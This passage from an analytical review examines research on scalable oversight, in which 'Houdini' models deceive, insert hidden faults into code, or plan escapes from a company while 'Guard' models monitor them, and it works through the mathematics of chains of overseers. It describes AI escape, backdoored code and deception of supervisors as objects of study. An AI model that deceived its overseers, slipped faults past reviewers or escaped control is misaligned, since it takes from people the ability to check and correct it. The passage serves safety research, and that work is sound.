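where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the data under the fit. An additional parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to be worth including, which means making the data at least 2.7 times as probable. A horizontal line with one parameter was not among the candidates. When they describe a curve as flat, they mean that the fitted slope was close to zero, not that this procedure preferred a flat line to a sloping one.

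Counting-to-21 was used to check the three-stage shape. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, because after each of the opponent's moves, the first player can add enough to make the two moves total five. Each model wrote a program to play for it instead of choosing moves itself, and a program with an error lost.

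All three stages appeared: skill was flat among the weakest models, rose with general Elo, and levelled off among models whose programs used the winning strategy. Some weaker models deviated from this pattern, and Engels and colleagues suspect the Arena scores are the cause. The check shows that the curve can describe real models, but Counting-to-21 has a simple perfect strategy, so models can easily reach its ceiling. Nobody knows of such a strategy for deceiving an overseer or catching a deceiver, so data are needed to find where those curves level off, if they do.

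### Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames

In Mafia, five villagers are the Guard and one Mafia player, whose identity they don't know, is the Houdini. Each night the Mafia player removes a villager, and each day the remaining players discuss and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins once only one villager is left. If every vote removes someone, the villagers have two chances, so voting at random would win them very roughly 40% of games.

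Both curves rise roughly linearly, and the Guard curve is steeper. Engels and colleagues conclude that general ability helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving. But the Guards can pool suspicions as a team, while the Houdini is alone, so the steeper slope might partly reflect better teamwork. Engels and colleagues list the single configuration of players as a limitation.

Backdoor Code uses 225 competition-level programming problems. The Houdini alters a correct program so that it still passes the usual tests but gives a wrong output on one input that the Houdini names. It has up to five attempts to do this, and loses if all of them fail. Otherwise, the Guard reviews the program five times, and the majority verdict decides whether it has noticed the change.

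Guards have the advantage in this game. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half of their games against the weakest Guards. But Houdini ratings rise steeply with capability, while Guard ratings stay nearly flat. Engels and colleagues call this pattern concerning because a sufficiently capable Houdini would overtake an equally capable Guard.

The steep slope is less worrying because it arose from stronger Houdinis producing working changes more often. Once a change worked, it was no more likely to escape the Guard. Suppose a Guard notices half of all working changes. A Houdini that produces one on 40% of the problems wins 20% of its games, and a Houdini that produces one on 80% wins 40%. The second has a rating about 170 points higher, though it is no harder to catch. This improvement must stop once every attempt works, so extending the line to much stronger models would overstate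 the threat unless they also learned to hide their changes better.

The Guard ratings also need caution, because every program that reaches the Guard contains a fault. A Guard that called everything suspicious would never lose, whereas a real reviewer has to let sound code through. The nearly flat Guard curve could mean that stronger models are no better at reviewing code, or that weaker ones make up for poor judgement by raising more alarms, which the game does not penalise.

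Wargames takes place at a fictional company close to building a general AI as capable as people. The company's AI, the Houdini, tries to escape while a second AI, the Guard, monitors it. In each of five simulated months, both submit five actions, and a third model, the Narrator, determines what happens and gives each player the information it would have. At the end, the Narrator decides whether the Houdini escaped. Each pairing played 50 games. Claude 3.5 Haiku was excluded because it often refused to take part, leaving 13 models, 169 pairings and 8,450 games.

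The Guard curve rises. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes the Houdini curve as mostly constant, while the paper's online summary describes it as rising slowly and says that the line fits the Guards much better. In both descriptions, ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. Engels and colleagues tried to make the Houdini curve rise by limiting the number of actions and telling the Narrator to be strict, but this changed little. They suggest that stronger Houdinis didn't win more because all the models relied on similar strategies.

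Another possible reason is the Narrator, which was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second-highest-rated player. A referee may not recognise a plan better than any it could think of itself. The Narrator also tended to reuse details, and the same invented scientist appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Stronger Guards did win more with this Narrator, so it must have responded to some differences in quality, but it may have responded less to the Houdinis' plans. Engels and colleagues also point out that planning an escape in a story is far from carrying one out.

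| Game | Models | Trials | Guard curve | Houdini curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 14 | Number of games not reported | Rises | Rises less steeply |
| Backdoor Code | 14 | 225 problems | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | 13 | 50 games per pairing | Rises | Mostly flat |
| Debate on TruthfulQA | 13 | 20 questions | Rises | Flat |

If the adversaries improve while the overseer stays the same, these curves predict that the overseer will do worse in Mafia and Backdoor Code and about as well as before in the other two games.

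### Debate with the judge as Guard

In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters are the Houdini. The debaters take opposite sides of a question and argue for three rounds, and each can read everything said before its turn. If the task includes an article, the judge never sees it. The Guard wins if the judge picks the correct answer, and the Houdini wins if the judge picks the wrong one, even though one of the debaters argued for the correct answer.

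Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, judges with higher general Elo had higher Guard ratings, while debaters' ratings stayed constant regardless of their general Elo. The results were similar on the QuALITY stories and the PrOntoQA logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about Wikipedia articles, both judges' and debaters' ratings changed little with general Elo.

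They consider this promising because it suggests that a model specialised in oversight could remain effective even against extremely persuasive debaters. A reader of the online summary asked whether it also means that the judge's ability to resist deception limits debate. In these fits it does, since the judge's accuracy depends only on the judge if the debaters' rating is constant.

A rising Guard curve also doesn't show that debate helps. If judges ignored the debaters and answered from their own knowledge, as they can on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, the plot would have the same shape that Engels and colleagues found. Ruling this out would require the same judges' accuracy without a debate, which the win-rate table doesn't include.

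### The earlier findings as Houdini slopes

The Houdini rating in Debate is different from the persuasiveness ratings in the earlier tournaments. Khan and colleagues' debaters gained points by winning the judge over to whichever answer they were defending. Here, a pair of debaters gains points only when the judge gets the answer wrong. The two are connected through the correct-answer advantage A, the amount by which a debater's rating is higher when it defends the correct answer. In self-play, A determines the judge's accuracy, and comparing the two Elo formulas gives

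A = the judge's Guard rating − the debaters' Houdini rating

With the same judge, a higher Houdini rating means a smaller advantage for the truth. Each earlier result about stronger debaters and consultants therefore corresponds to a rising or falling Houdini curve.

| Houdini curve | A fixed judge facing stronger debaters or consultants | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Becomes less accurate | Khan and colleagues' consultancies |
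| Flat | Is about as accurate as before | Panickssery and colleagues' mathematics debates |
| Falls | Becomes more accurate | Khan and colleagues' debates on QuALITY |

The horizontal axis in the original studies was usually the consultants' win rate or the debaters' tournament rating rather than general Elo, so the table shows the direction of each trend but not its steepness.

The paper describes the flat curve as expected because debate is adversarial. That reasoning holds for each debater's win rate, which stays at 50% in self-play, but not for judge accuracy. A flat curve means stronger debaters got better at defending right and wrong answers by the same amount. Accuracy could also have risen or fallen, and Khan and colleagues did not get a flat curve.

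Of the four candidate fits, only the straight line could have sloped downwards. The double ReLU's definition requires α to be positive, which is sensible for a player who is always trying to beat the overseer, since more ability should never make it worse at that. But in Debate, one half of the Houdini is trying to help the judge reach the right answer, so more ability can lower the pair's rating.

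Engels and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found that better judges were more accurate in debate. The two studies' results for debaters conflict, although Engels and colleagues describe their debate results as consistent with those of Khan and colleagues.

### Why the debaters' curve might be flat

The results on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA need little explanation. Both are closed tasks, and Kenton and colleagues also found no clear trend with debater strength on them. The QuALITY results are harder to explain because the judge can't read the story and so needs the debaters.

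A narrow range of debaters does not explain this. Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both used in the newer study, are 137 points apart in a May 2026 copy of the Arena table, DataLearner's *Text Generation Arena 文本生成模型排行榜* (2026). In the same table, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo is 88 points below the first GPT-4-Turbo. Debaters built on these two models were at the bottom and top of Khan and colleagues' tournament.

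The number of questions is a more likely cause. If each pairing debated each of the 20 questions once, every debater's rating is based on 260 verdicts by 13 judges. At a judge accuracy of 75%, the standard error would be about 25 Elo points if the verdicts were independent, which they aren't fully, because they all concern the same 20 questions. If stronger debaters raised accuracy from 70% at the bottom of the range to 76% at the top, the Houdini curve would fall by 53 points, only about twice the uncertainty of the fitted line even under these favourable assumptions. The study could therefore easily have missed a modest effect on QuALITY, though it could have detected a large one.

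Opposite effects on different judges may also have cancelled out. An Elo fit gives each pair of debaters a single rating for all judges, as if a stronger debater moved every judge's accuracy in the same direction. If a stronger debater raised a capable judge's accuracy from 80% to 86% and lowered a weak judge's from 55% to 45%, the gain of 74 Elo points and the loss of 70 would leave the debater's rating almost unchanged. Carro and colleagues found something similar when they compared judges' accuracy before and after debates. GPT-5.2 improved, while a model with 4 billion parameters got much worse. Several judges in Engels and colleagues' study had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, while Khan and colleagues' weakest judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo.

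The debaters also became stronger in different ways. Khan and colleagues selected among drafts, which increased the number of verified quotations, whereas Engels and colleagues only switched to models with higher Arena scores. Models that people prefer in chat may not be much better at finding the passage that settles a question. But Kenton and colleagues also used mostly single-draft debaters and still found a modest rise in judge accuracy on tasks with an article, so this can't be the whole explanation.

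The flat curve on QuALITY is therefore weak evidence against Khan and colleagues' result, which is based on 400 questions. The results on closed tasks are easier to accept because they agree with other studies that used different models.

### Arena scores as a measure of ability

All the slopes depend on the horizontal axis, which is based on Arena scores, and these measure which answers people prefer. A model can improve its score by being friendlier or by formatting its answers better. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena in April 2025, while the oversight experiments were still running, that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick "customized" to optimise for human preference. That model wasn't in the study, but the episode shows that a company can tune a model for the votes. Users also often can't check the answers they vote on, so an Arena score partly measures how convincing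 a model is. This is a problem for research on persuasion, because it makes general Elo harder to separate from persuasiveness.

The leaderboard scores also change over time. When Engels and colleagues collected them, their margins of error were at most 8 points. By May 2026, the scores of most of the same models had changed by far more than that, according to DataLearner's copy of the leaderboard.

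| Model | Score in the study | Score in May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1356 | 1360 | +4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1255 | 1318 | +63 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1236 | 1323 | +87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1220 | 1288 | +68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1207 | 1276 | +69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1192 | 1266 | +74 |
| Qwen2 72B | 1187 | 1261 | +74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1176 | 1211 | +35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1152 | 1223 | +71 |

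Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several revisions to its calculations, while these models themselves didn't get better in the meantime. In July 2025, for example, Arena strengthened its filter for repetitive prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and improved how it reduces the weight of comparisons between models that appear often. In May 2026, it started counting votes from a new source and corrected for two biases in them.

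The weaker models mostly gained more than the stronger ones, which changes the slopes, whereas an equal rise for every model would not. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 204 points ahead of Llama 3 8B in the study but is only 137 points ahead in the newer table, so the same difference in game skill between them would now give a slope about one and a half times as steep. Some models have also changed places. Claude 3.5 Haiku has overtaken Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 3 8B has overtaken its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Stretching or shrinking the axis affects the Guard and Houdini slopes equally, so the finding that one is steeper than the other is more reliable than the value of either slope.

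ChatGPT-4o is missing from the table because the name covers several versions. An early 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face lists the January version at 1374, close to the 1377 in the study. A new version dates from 26 March 2025, partway through the experiments, which ran from 20 February to 20 April. Engels and colleagues note that the model may have changed during this time but don't think this affected their results much. The rightmost point on each curve may still combine results from two versions.

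### Where current models stand

The best current models are probably around 170 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second-strongest model in the study, and well beyond the range in which anyone has measured the curves. In the May 2026 table, the best model was 142 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the top score has since risen by 25 points. On 22 November 2026, the highest score on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was 1527, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was in 217th place out of 427. The study's score of 1377 for Gemini 2.0 Flash is not directly comparable with 1527 because it comes from a different version of the scale.

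A lead of 142 points means voters prefer the stronger model in about 69% of comparisons. This seems a small margin for more than a year of progress. It may be partly because voters ask everyday questions. When both models answer a question well, voters have little reason to prefer the better one. General Elo would then level off, as skill does in a simple game. If models' ability to deceive or detect deception kept growing while their Arena scores barely rose, the real curves would become much steeper to the right of the study's data.

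Other measures already rank the strongest models differently. Epoch AI's *Models*, a database with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, ranks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, first. Arena added Astra to its text leaderboard on 11 September, but no OpenAI model was among the top 15 in November. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the leaderboard since February, was seventh. An analysis of oversight with current models could produce quite different slopes depending on which of these scales it used.

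### Few models, and adversaries that only follow instructions

The models in the study spanned 274 points, a gap at which voters should prefer the strongest model to the weakest about 83% of the time. Engels and colleagues use these curves to make calculations for gaps of 400 points or more, which requires extending the lines past the data. The fits would not show a plateau just above 1377, and such a plateau would change the predictions considerably.

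Each curve also has only 13 or 14 points, and 11 of the 14 models come from Google or Meta. The four with the highest scores are ChatGPT-4o and three Gemini models, while three of the four lowest are Llama models. A difference between the Gemini and Llama families, for instance in how readily they suspect others of lying, would therefore look like an effect of general ability. In Wargames, the Narrator is also a Gemini model. Judges sometimes favour their own family, and with these players such a bias would push both curves upwards.

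Another weakness, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge, is that the Houdinis were ordinary models told to deceive or escape. Many were proprietary, so the researchers couldn't train them to behave adversarially. Companies train their assistants not to deceive or escape, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals in Wargames show that a Houdini's results can depend on willingness as well as skill. If more capable models were also less willing, or tried less hard, the Houdini curves would be flatter than those of models making a full effort to win.

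Training can also change a model's skill in a game without changing its general ability much. Arnesen and colleagues' debater gained about 270 Elo points over its starting version through practice alone, almost as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest models on the general scale in this study. The judge became slightly more accurate because the debater had an opponent with the same training. In Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames, nobody on the Houdini's side is working for the Guard, so training would probably raise the Houdini curve. The present curves are therefore likely to understate what an adversary with a given Arena score could do in those games, unless the Guards were trained as well.

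## Chains of overseers: the calculation and its assumptions

Each game in the four-game study put one Guard against one Houdini. A person overseeing a system far more capable than any human could lose such a game almost every time. Nested scalable oversight is meant to avoid this by dividing the capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model. If that works, people trust the stronger model too and let it oversee the next one, until the chain reaches the system they most need to control.

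Researchers have discussed chains of overseers for years, often under the name bootstrapping, but mostly without numbers. Engels and colleagues contrast this with the limits American regulators set for other dangerous technologies: a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour for civilian aircraft, and a rate of core damage below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. To get a comparable figure for oversight, they used their fitted curves to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed.

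### The probability that a chain succeeds

The calculation uses five quantities:

- G, the general gap, is the general Elo of the target Houdini minus that of the starting Guard.
- D, the domain gap, is the target Houdini's rating in the oversight game minus the starting Guard's rating in it. If D is positive, the Houdini would usually win a direct match.
- mG and mH are the slopes of the Guard and Houdini curves, or how many rating points in the game each extra point of general Elo brings.
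- n is the number of steps, which all cover the same amount of general Elo.

Suppose the starting Guard has a general Elo of 1100 and the target has 1500. In a chain of two steps, the Guard oversees a model at 1300, and that model then oversees the target. Each intermediate model plays once as the Houdini and once as the Guard, while the target plays only as the Houdini.

At step i, the Houdini's lead over its Guard in the game is

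L(i) = D − mH × G × (n − i)/n − mG × G × (i − 1)/n

The second term is there because the Houdinis before the last one are weaker than the target. The third is there because the Guards after the first one are stronger than the starting Guard. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its success probability is the product of the Guards' win probabilities:

p(n) = 1/(1 + 10^(L(1)/400)) × 1/(1 + 10^(L(2)/400)) × … × 1/(1 + 10^(L(n)/400))

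If both slopes are 1, the terms with i cancel and every step is equally hard. The formula becomes

p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

Here D − G is the Houdini's lead over a Guard with the same general Elo, and G/n is the extra lead it gets from being one step more capable. Equal steps are best when the slopes are equal. When the slopes differ, a chain with unequal steps could do better, so the calculation may slightly underestimate how well the best possible chain performs.

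The formula covers only the sloping parts of the curves, but Engels and colleagues show that the flat parts add little. For example, if the starting Guard already plays as well as the game allows, a more capable Guard would play no better, so one step is best.

### Easier steps and more chances to fail

The table gives two examples, both with slopes of 1 and a general gap of 400 points. With D = 0, the starting Guard and the target are equally good at the game, and a Guard would beat a Houdini of the same general ability 91% of the time. With D = 400, a Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability are evenly matched.

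| Steps | Each step, D = 0 | Whole chain, D = 0 | Each step, D = 400 | Whole chain, D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

In both examples, shorter steps make the Guard more likely to win each one, but it has to win all of them. With D = 0, going from one step to two raises the Guard's chance at each step from 50% to 76%, which is enough to make up for having to win twice. A third step raises it only to 82%, which doesn't make up for having to win a third time. However short the steps get, a Guard can't win more than 91% of them, because that is its win rate against a Houdini no more capable than itself. A chain of ten steps would succeed only 31% of the time.

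With D = 400, even the shortest step would be a coin toss, so dividing the gap never pays.

The numerical experiments gave a seemingly paradoxical result: if D stays the same and G increases, the chain becomes more likely to succeed. With D = 0, the best chain succeeds 58% of the time at a general gap of 400 and 88% at a gap of 800. This is because the comparison changes the game as well as the target. If a target 800 points more capable than the Guard is only its equal in the game, the Houdinis in between must be much worse at the game, and the chain can use them as easy steps.

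When the game is fixed, a more capable target plays it better. In the game from the first example, raising the general gap to 800 points raises D to 400. The best chain then has four steps instead of two and succeeds 33% of the time instead of 58%. As the gap grows, the best chain gets longer but still succeeds less often.

### Three limiting cases

Engels and colleagues found no general formula for the best number of steps, but solved three special cases with both slopes equal to 1.

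When the game strongly favours the Guard, so that D is far below zero, the best number of steps approaches

G × ln(10)/400

Each step then spans about 174 points of general Elo. For a gap of 1500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and the best whole number is nine. D drops out because failures at each step are now so rare that the chain's failure rate is roughly the sum of the steps' failure rates, and lowering D further reduces all of these by the same factor. This leaves a tradeoff between the number of steps and the difficulty of each.

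For a gap of 400 points, two steps work best, but the benefit over one step is modest. With D = −800, one step fails 0.99% of the time, two steps 0.63% and three steps 0.64%. To reduce failures to one in 10,000, the starting Guard would need to be rated about 1,600 points above the target with one step and about 1,520 with two. The benefit is much larger for a gap of 1,500 points, where nine steps would fail about 240 times less often than one.

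One step is best when the game strongly favours the Houdini, so that D is very large. A Guard would then lose even to an equally capable Houdini, so an intermediate model only adds another game that the Guard will probably lose. With G = 400 and D = 1200, one step succeeds 0.1% of the time and two steps succeed 0.001% of the time.

The last case is D = G, where Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched. One step is again always best. With r = 10^(G/400), one step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + r), and two steps succeed with probability 1/(1 + √r)² = 1/(1 + 2√r + r). The extra term 2√r in the denominator makes the second probability lower, and more steps add more such terms.

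This case is on the boundary of the region where chains can help. At a general gap of 400, two steps beat one only if a Guard leads a Houdini of equal general ability by more than about 174 points, which means winning 73% of such games. At a gap of 800, a lead of about 39 points is enough. In the numerical experiments with slopes of 1, 2 and 3, the boundary lies roughly where D equals G times the average of the two slopes.

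### Estimates for the four games

To apply the model to Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames, Engels and colleagues assumed that every Guard and Houdini lies exactly on the fitted lines and that the lines continue without levelling off. They then chose the number of steps with the highest success probability. The estimates published with the conference version are:

| Game | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
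|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Increases |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Increases |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Two over a limited range, then one |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Increases |

Another version of the paper gives 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames, so the decimals are not very reliable. The estimates fall as the gap grows, and are near zero beyond a gap of about 1000 points, according to the paper's online summary.

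In Backdoor Code, the Guards start with an advantage, but the Houdinis improve faster as ability increases. Over moderate gaps in ability, the Guards are still ahead at each level, and an intermediate overseer helps. Over larger gaps, the later games in the chain would take place at levels where the Houdinis are ahead, so overseeing in a single step is better.

For the other three games, the paper attributes the increase in the best number of steps to the Guards' steeper curves, which give more capable Guards a larger advantage. But the Houdini curve has to rise too. If it were completely flat, the first Guard would face an opponent as strong as the target however short the step was. Extra steps would then only add chances to fail, so one step would be best at every gap. So if the best number of steps did increase in Debate and Wargames, the fitted Houdini curves can't have been completely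 flat, although the paper describes both as roughly constant.

This also helps explain why Wargames has the lowest estimate even though its Guards improve faster than its Houdinis. If the Houdini curve is flat, the Guard curve has a slope of 1, and the starting Guard is 400 points behind, that Guard wins the first game 9% of the time. Later Guards may be far better, but the chain reaches them only if the first one wins.

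The online summary recommends designing games in which Guards start ahead of Houdinis and improve faster. For a gap of a few hundred points, the starting advantage may matter more than the slopes. A shallow Houdini curve helps a single overseer against stronger targets, but it also removes the weak intermediate opponents that make a chain useful.

### What guessing would achieve

The Debate estimate looks much better than the others mainly because guessing works better in that game. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all single debates, which is almost as good as the 51.7% estimated for a chain with the best number of steps. The estimate for a single step can't be higher than 51.7%.

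The Elo formula doesn't include the 50% floor set by guessing. As the gap between judge and debaters grows, the predicted win rate falls towards zero. Judges do sometimes score below 50% when debaters mislead them, but a judge who realised it was outmatched could go back to guessing. The floor would be lower in a chain, because two guesses in a row are both right only 25% of the time.

Mafia has a similar problem. Villagers who voted at random would win very roughly 40% of games, but the villagers' estimated chance of winning a single game at a 400-point gap is at most 13.5%. That estimate could be right only if the Mafia player's arguments made their votes far worse than random. In Backdoor Code, a Guard could win every game by raising an alarm each time. The four percentages therefore don't rank the games by how safe oversight would be in each.

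### A gap wider than the data

The widest gap between any pair of models that played each other in the study was 274 points, so no pair played across a gap of 400. The 1000-point gap at which the chance of success is close to zero is more than three times the widest gap measured.

Small errors in the slopes matter at these distances. If the true Houdini slope differed from the fitted one by 0.25, the target's rating would be off by 100 points at a gap of 400, and a predicted single-step success rate of 50% could be 36% or 64%. The estimate for Backdoor Code is too pessimistic if its steep Houdini curve levels off beyond the data, while the estimates for the other games are too optimistic if their Guard curves level off first.

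Intermediate steps partly avoid this problem, because a chain of two steps over 400 points needs only games across gaps of 200 points, which the study did measure. But if the chain started near the middle of the tested range, the second game would still involve models beyond that range.

Engels and colleagues call the games relatively simple and consider tests in more realistic settings the most important next step. In their online summary, they argue that applying the framework to realistic games could estimate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is often said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The current percentages can't be used as such an estimate because they are win rates in invented games, and a single game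 is a poor model of a long period of supervision.

How much safety a win rate provides depends on how the overseer uses its verdicts. Suppose a judge is right in 60% of debates and its errors are independent. If people decide whether to trust a model by the majority verdict of 101 such debates, they will reach the right decision about 98% of the time. But if a single missed attack is fatal, a Guard that stops 99% of attacks has only a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row. Engels and colleagues similarly warn that in Backdoor Code, an error rate below 1% could still be disastrous if the code matters for national security.

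### From winning a game to trusting a model

Multiplying the win probabilities treats the steps as independent, which could make the estimates too high or too low. If each Guard in the two-step chain wins 76% of the time, the chain could succeed as often as 76% of the time if the same circumstances cause both failures, and would succeed 52% of the time if the two failures never occur together. Independence gives 58%, towards the lower end of that range.

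A more serious assumption is that a model becomes fully trustworthy once it has lost as the Houdini. In Wargames, a Guard wins if the AI hasn't escaped after five simulated months, but being contained gives the AI no reason to guard the next AI honestly. Catching a model that tampered with a program doesn't make it an honest reviewer either. Some further process, such as retraining, has to turn the contained model into a reliable overseer, and the calculation assumes this process always succeeds.

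A lower rate can remove the benefit of a chain. Let t be the probability that an overseen model becomes trustworthy, and suppose that an untrustworthy overseer always lets the next model through. A chain of n steps has n − 1 intermediate overseers, so its success probability becomes

p(n) × t^(n − 1)

In the example with G = 400 and D = 0, two steps beat one only if t is above about 87%. In a chain of nine steps, a t of 95% would by itself reduce the chance of success by a third. The chain can fail in this way even if the models do not collude, although collusion would make failure more likely.

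Training can pass flaws on as well. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines what happens as companies hand their research over to AI agents, describes a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of agents is more capable than the last and inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it. If overseers also help train their successors, t could fall from one step to the next. The paper also argues that human oversight already depends increasingly on AI review, with people checking only a small part of what agents do, usually after other agents have reviewed it. The paper describes a risk but doesn't give a value for t.

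The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that oversight can suffer when reviews rely on the same evidence, and that failures can persist across successors when attempts to correct them don't work. It recommends independent reviews and matched comparisons to check that oversight still works after a system changes. In a chain, this would mean testing each new overseer with problems that its own overseer didn't choose.

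*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further, arguing on theoretical grounds that safety certificates for each stage never combine into a certificate that a changing system will stay safe. An overseer would have to check the system again after every change, and in the meantime the new version would already be acting. Adding a second overseer to supervise the first doesn't solve this, because the same problem arises at the next level.

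This argument concerns guarantees, whereas Engels and colleagues estimate probabilities, so it doesn't refute their numbers. A procedure that can't guarantee safety may still reduce risk a great deal. But the argument does identify a gap in the model, which assumes that each overseer plays once and then stays trustworthy forever. An overseer that keeps learning or changing after its own test can become less reliable, and the formula doesn't account for this.

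### Chains that researchers have run

Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains from measurements of single games and didn't run a chain of two or more steps. There is also no evidence from everyday use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

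The closest experiments come from research on weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers use the correct answers to check how well the stronger model learned the task. In a chain, the stronger model then labels examples for a still stronger one.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, using two sizes between the weakest model and the strongest. For finding the best move in chess puzzles, the chain worked much better than direct training, especially for the largest models. Direct training recovered more than 40% of the gap between weak and strong performance when the models were close in size, but almost none when the smallest models supervised much larger ones. Preliminary experiments on language tasks found only small improvements from a chain, and there was no improvement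 in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

The difference fits the trade-off in the nested oversight model. On chess puzzles, a larger gap made direct supervision much less effective, so smaller steps helped. On the other tasks, the share of the gap that the strong model recovered stayed about the same or rose as the gap grew, so smaller steps helped little.

A chain may also make deception harder. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), weak models supervised Mistral-7B either directly or through an intermediate model. With an intermediate model, Mistral-7B generalised better and had consistently lower deception scores. The paper suggests that this is because the intermediate model has some knowledge the weak one lacks, which leaves the strong model fewer opportunities to deceive its supervisor. But the paper describes the improvement as only partial, and results from one small final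 model aren't enough to tell whether the improvement would hold over a much longer chain.

A newer paper, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), found no benefit from chains. It used a training method in which a student writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. The first teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter expert trained with reinforcement learning. Of the eight chains tested, some went through every intermediate size up to 14 billion parameters and others skipped sizes. Every chain did worse than learning directly from the small expert. The table gives the best scores with the standard version of the method.

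| Size of the final student | Through a chain | Directly from the 0.5-billion-parameter expert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 70.0–71.3% | 72.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 76.8% | 77.7% |

Longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones, by at most 2.7 points, whereas on chess puzzles they brought gains. The proposed explanation is that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has new capabilities to pass on, and the intermediate models apparently had none that the final student needed.

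Better labels might make each link of a chain more reliable. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes estimating when to trust a weak teacher's labels before a stronger model trains on them. The paper describes this as separate from changes to the training procedure, such as chains, so researchers could in principle combine the two. If the estimates were good at every step, fewer of one model's mistakes would reach the next.

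Success in these experiments mostly means learning a task from imperfect labels, and the stronger model isn't trying to defeat its supervisor. The experiments show that intermediate models can help or hurt, but they don't measure how often a model that once tried to escape or cheat would become an honest overseer. Engels and colleagues suggest connecting the two lines of research by treating training on weak labels as another oversight game. Researchers could fit Guard and Houdini ratings to it, calculate the best number of steps, and train the chain to test the prediction.
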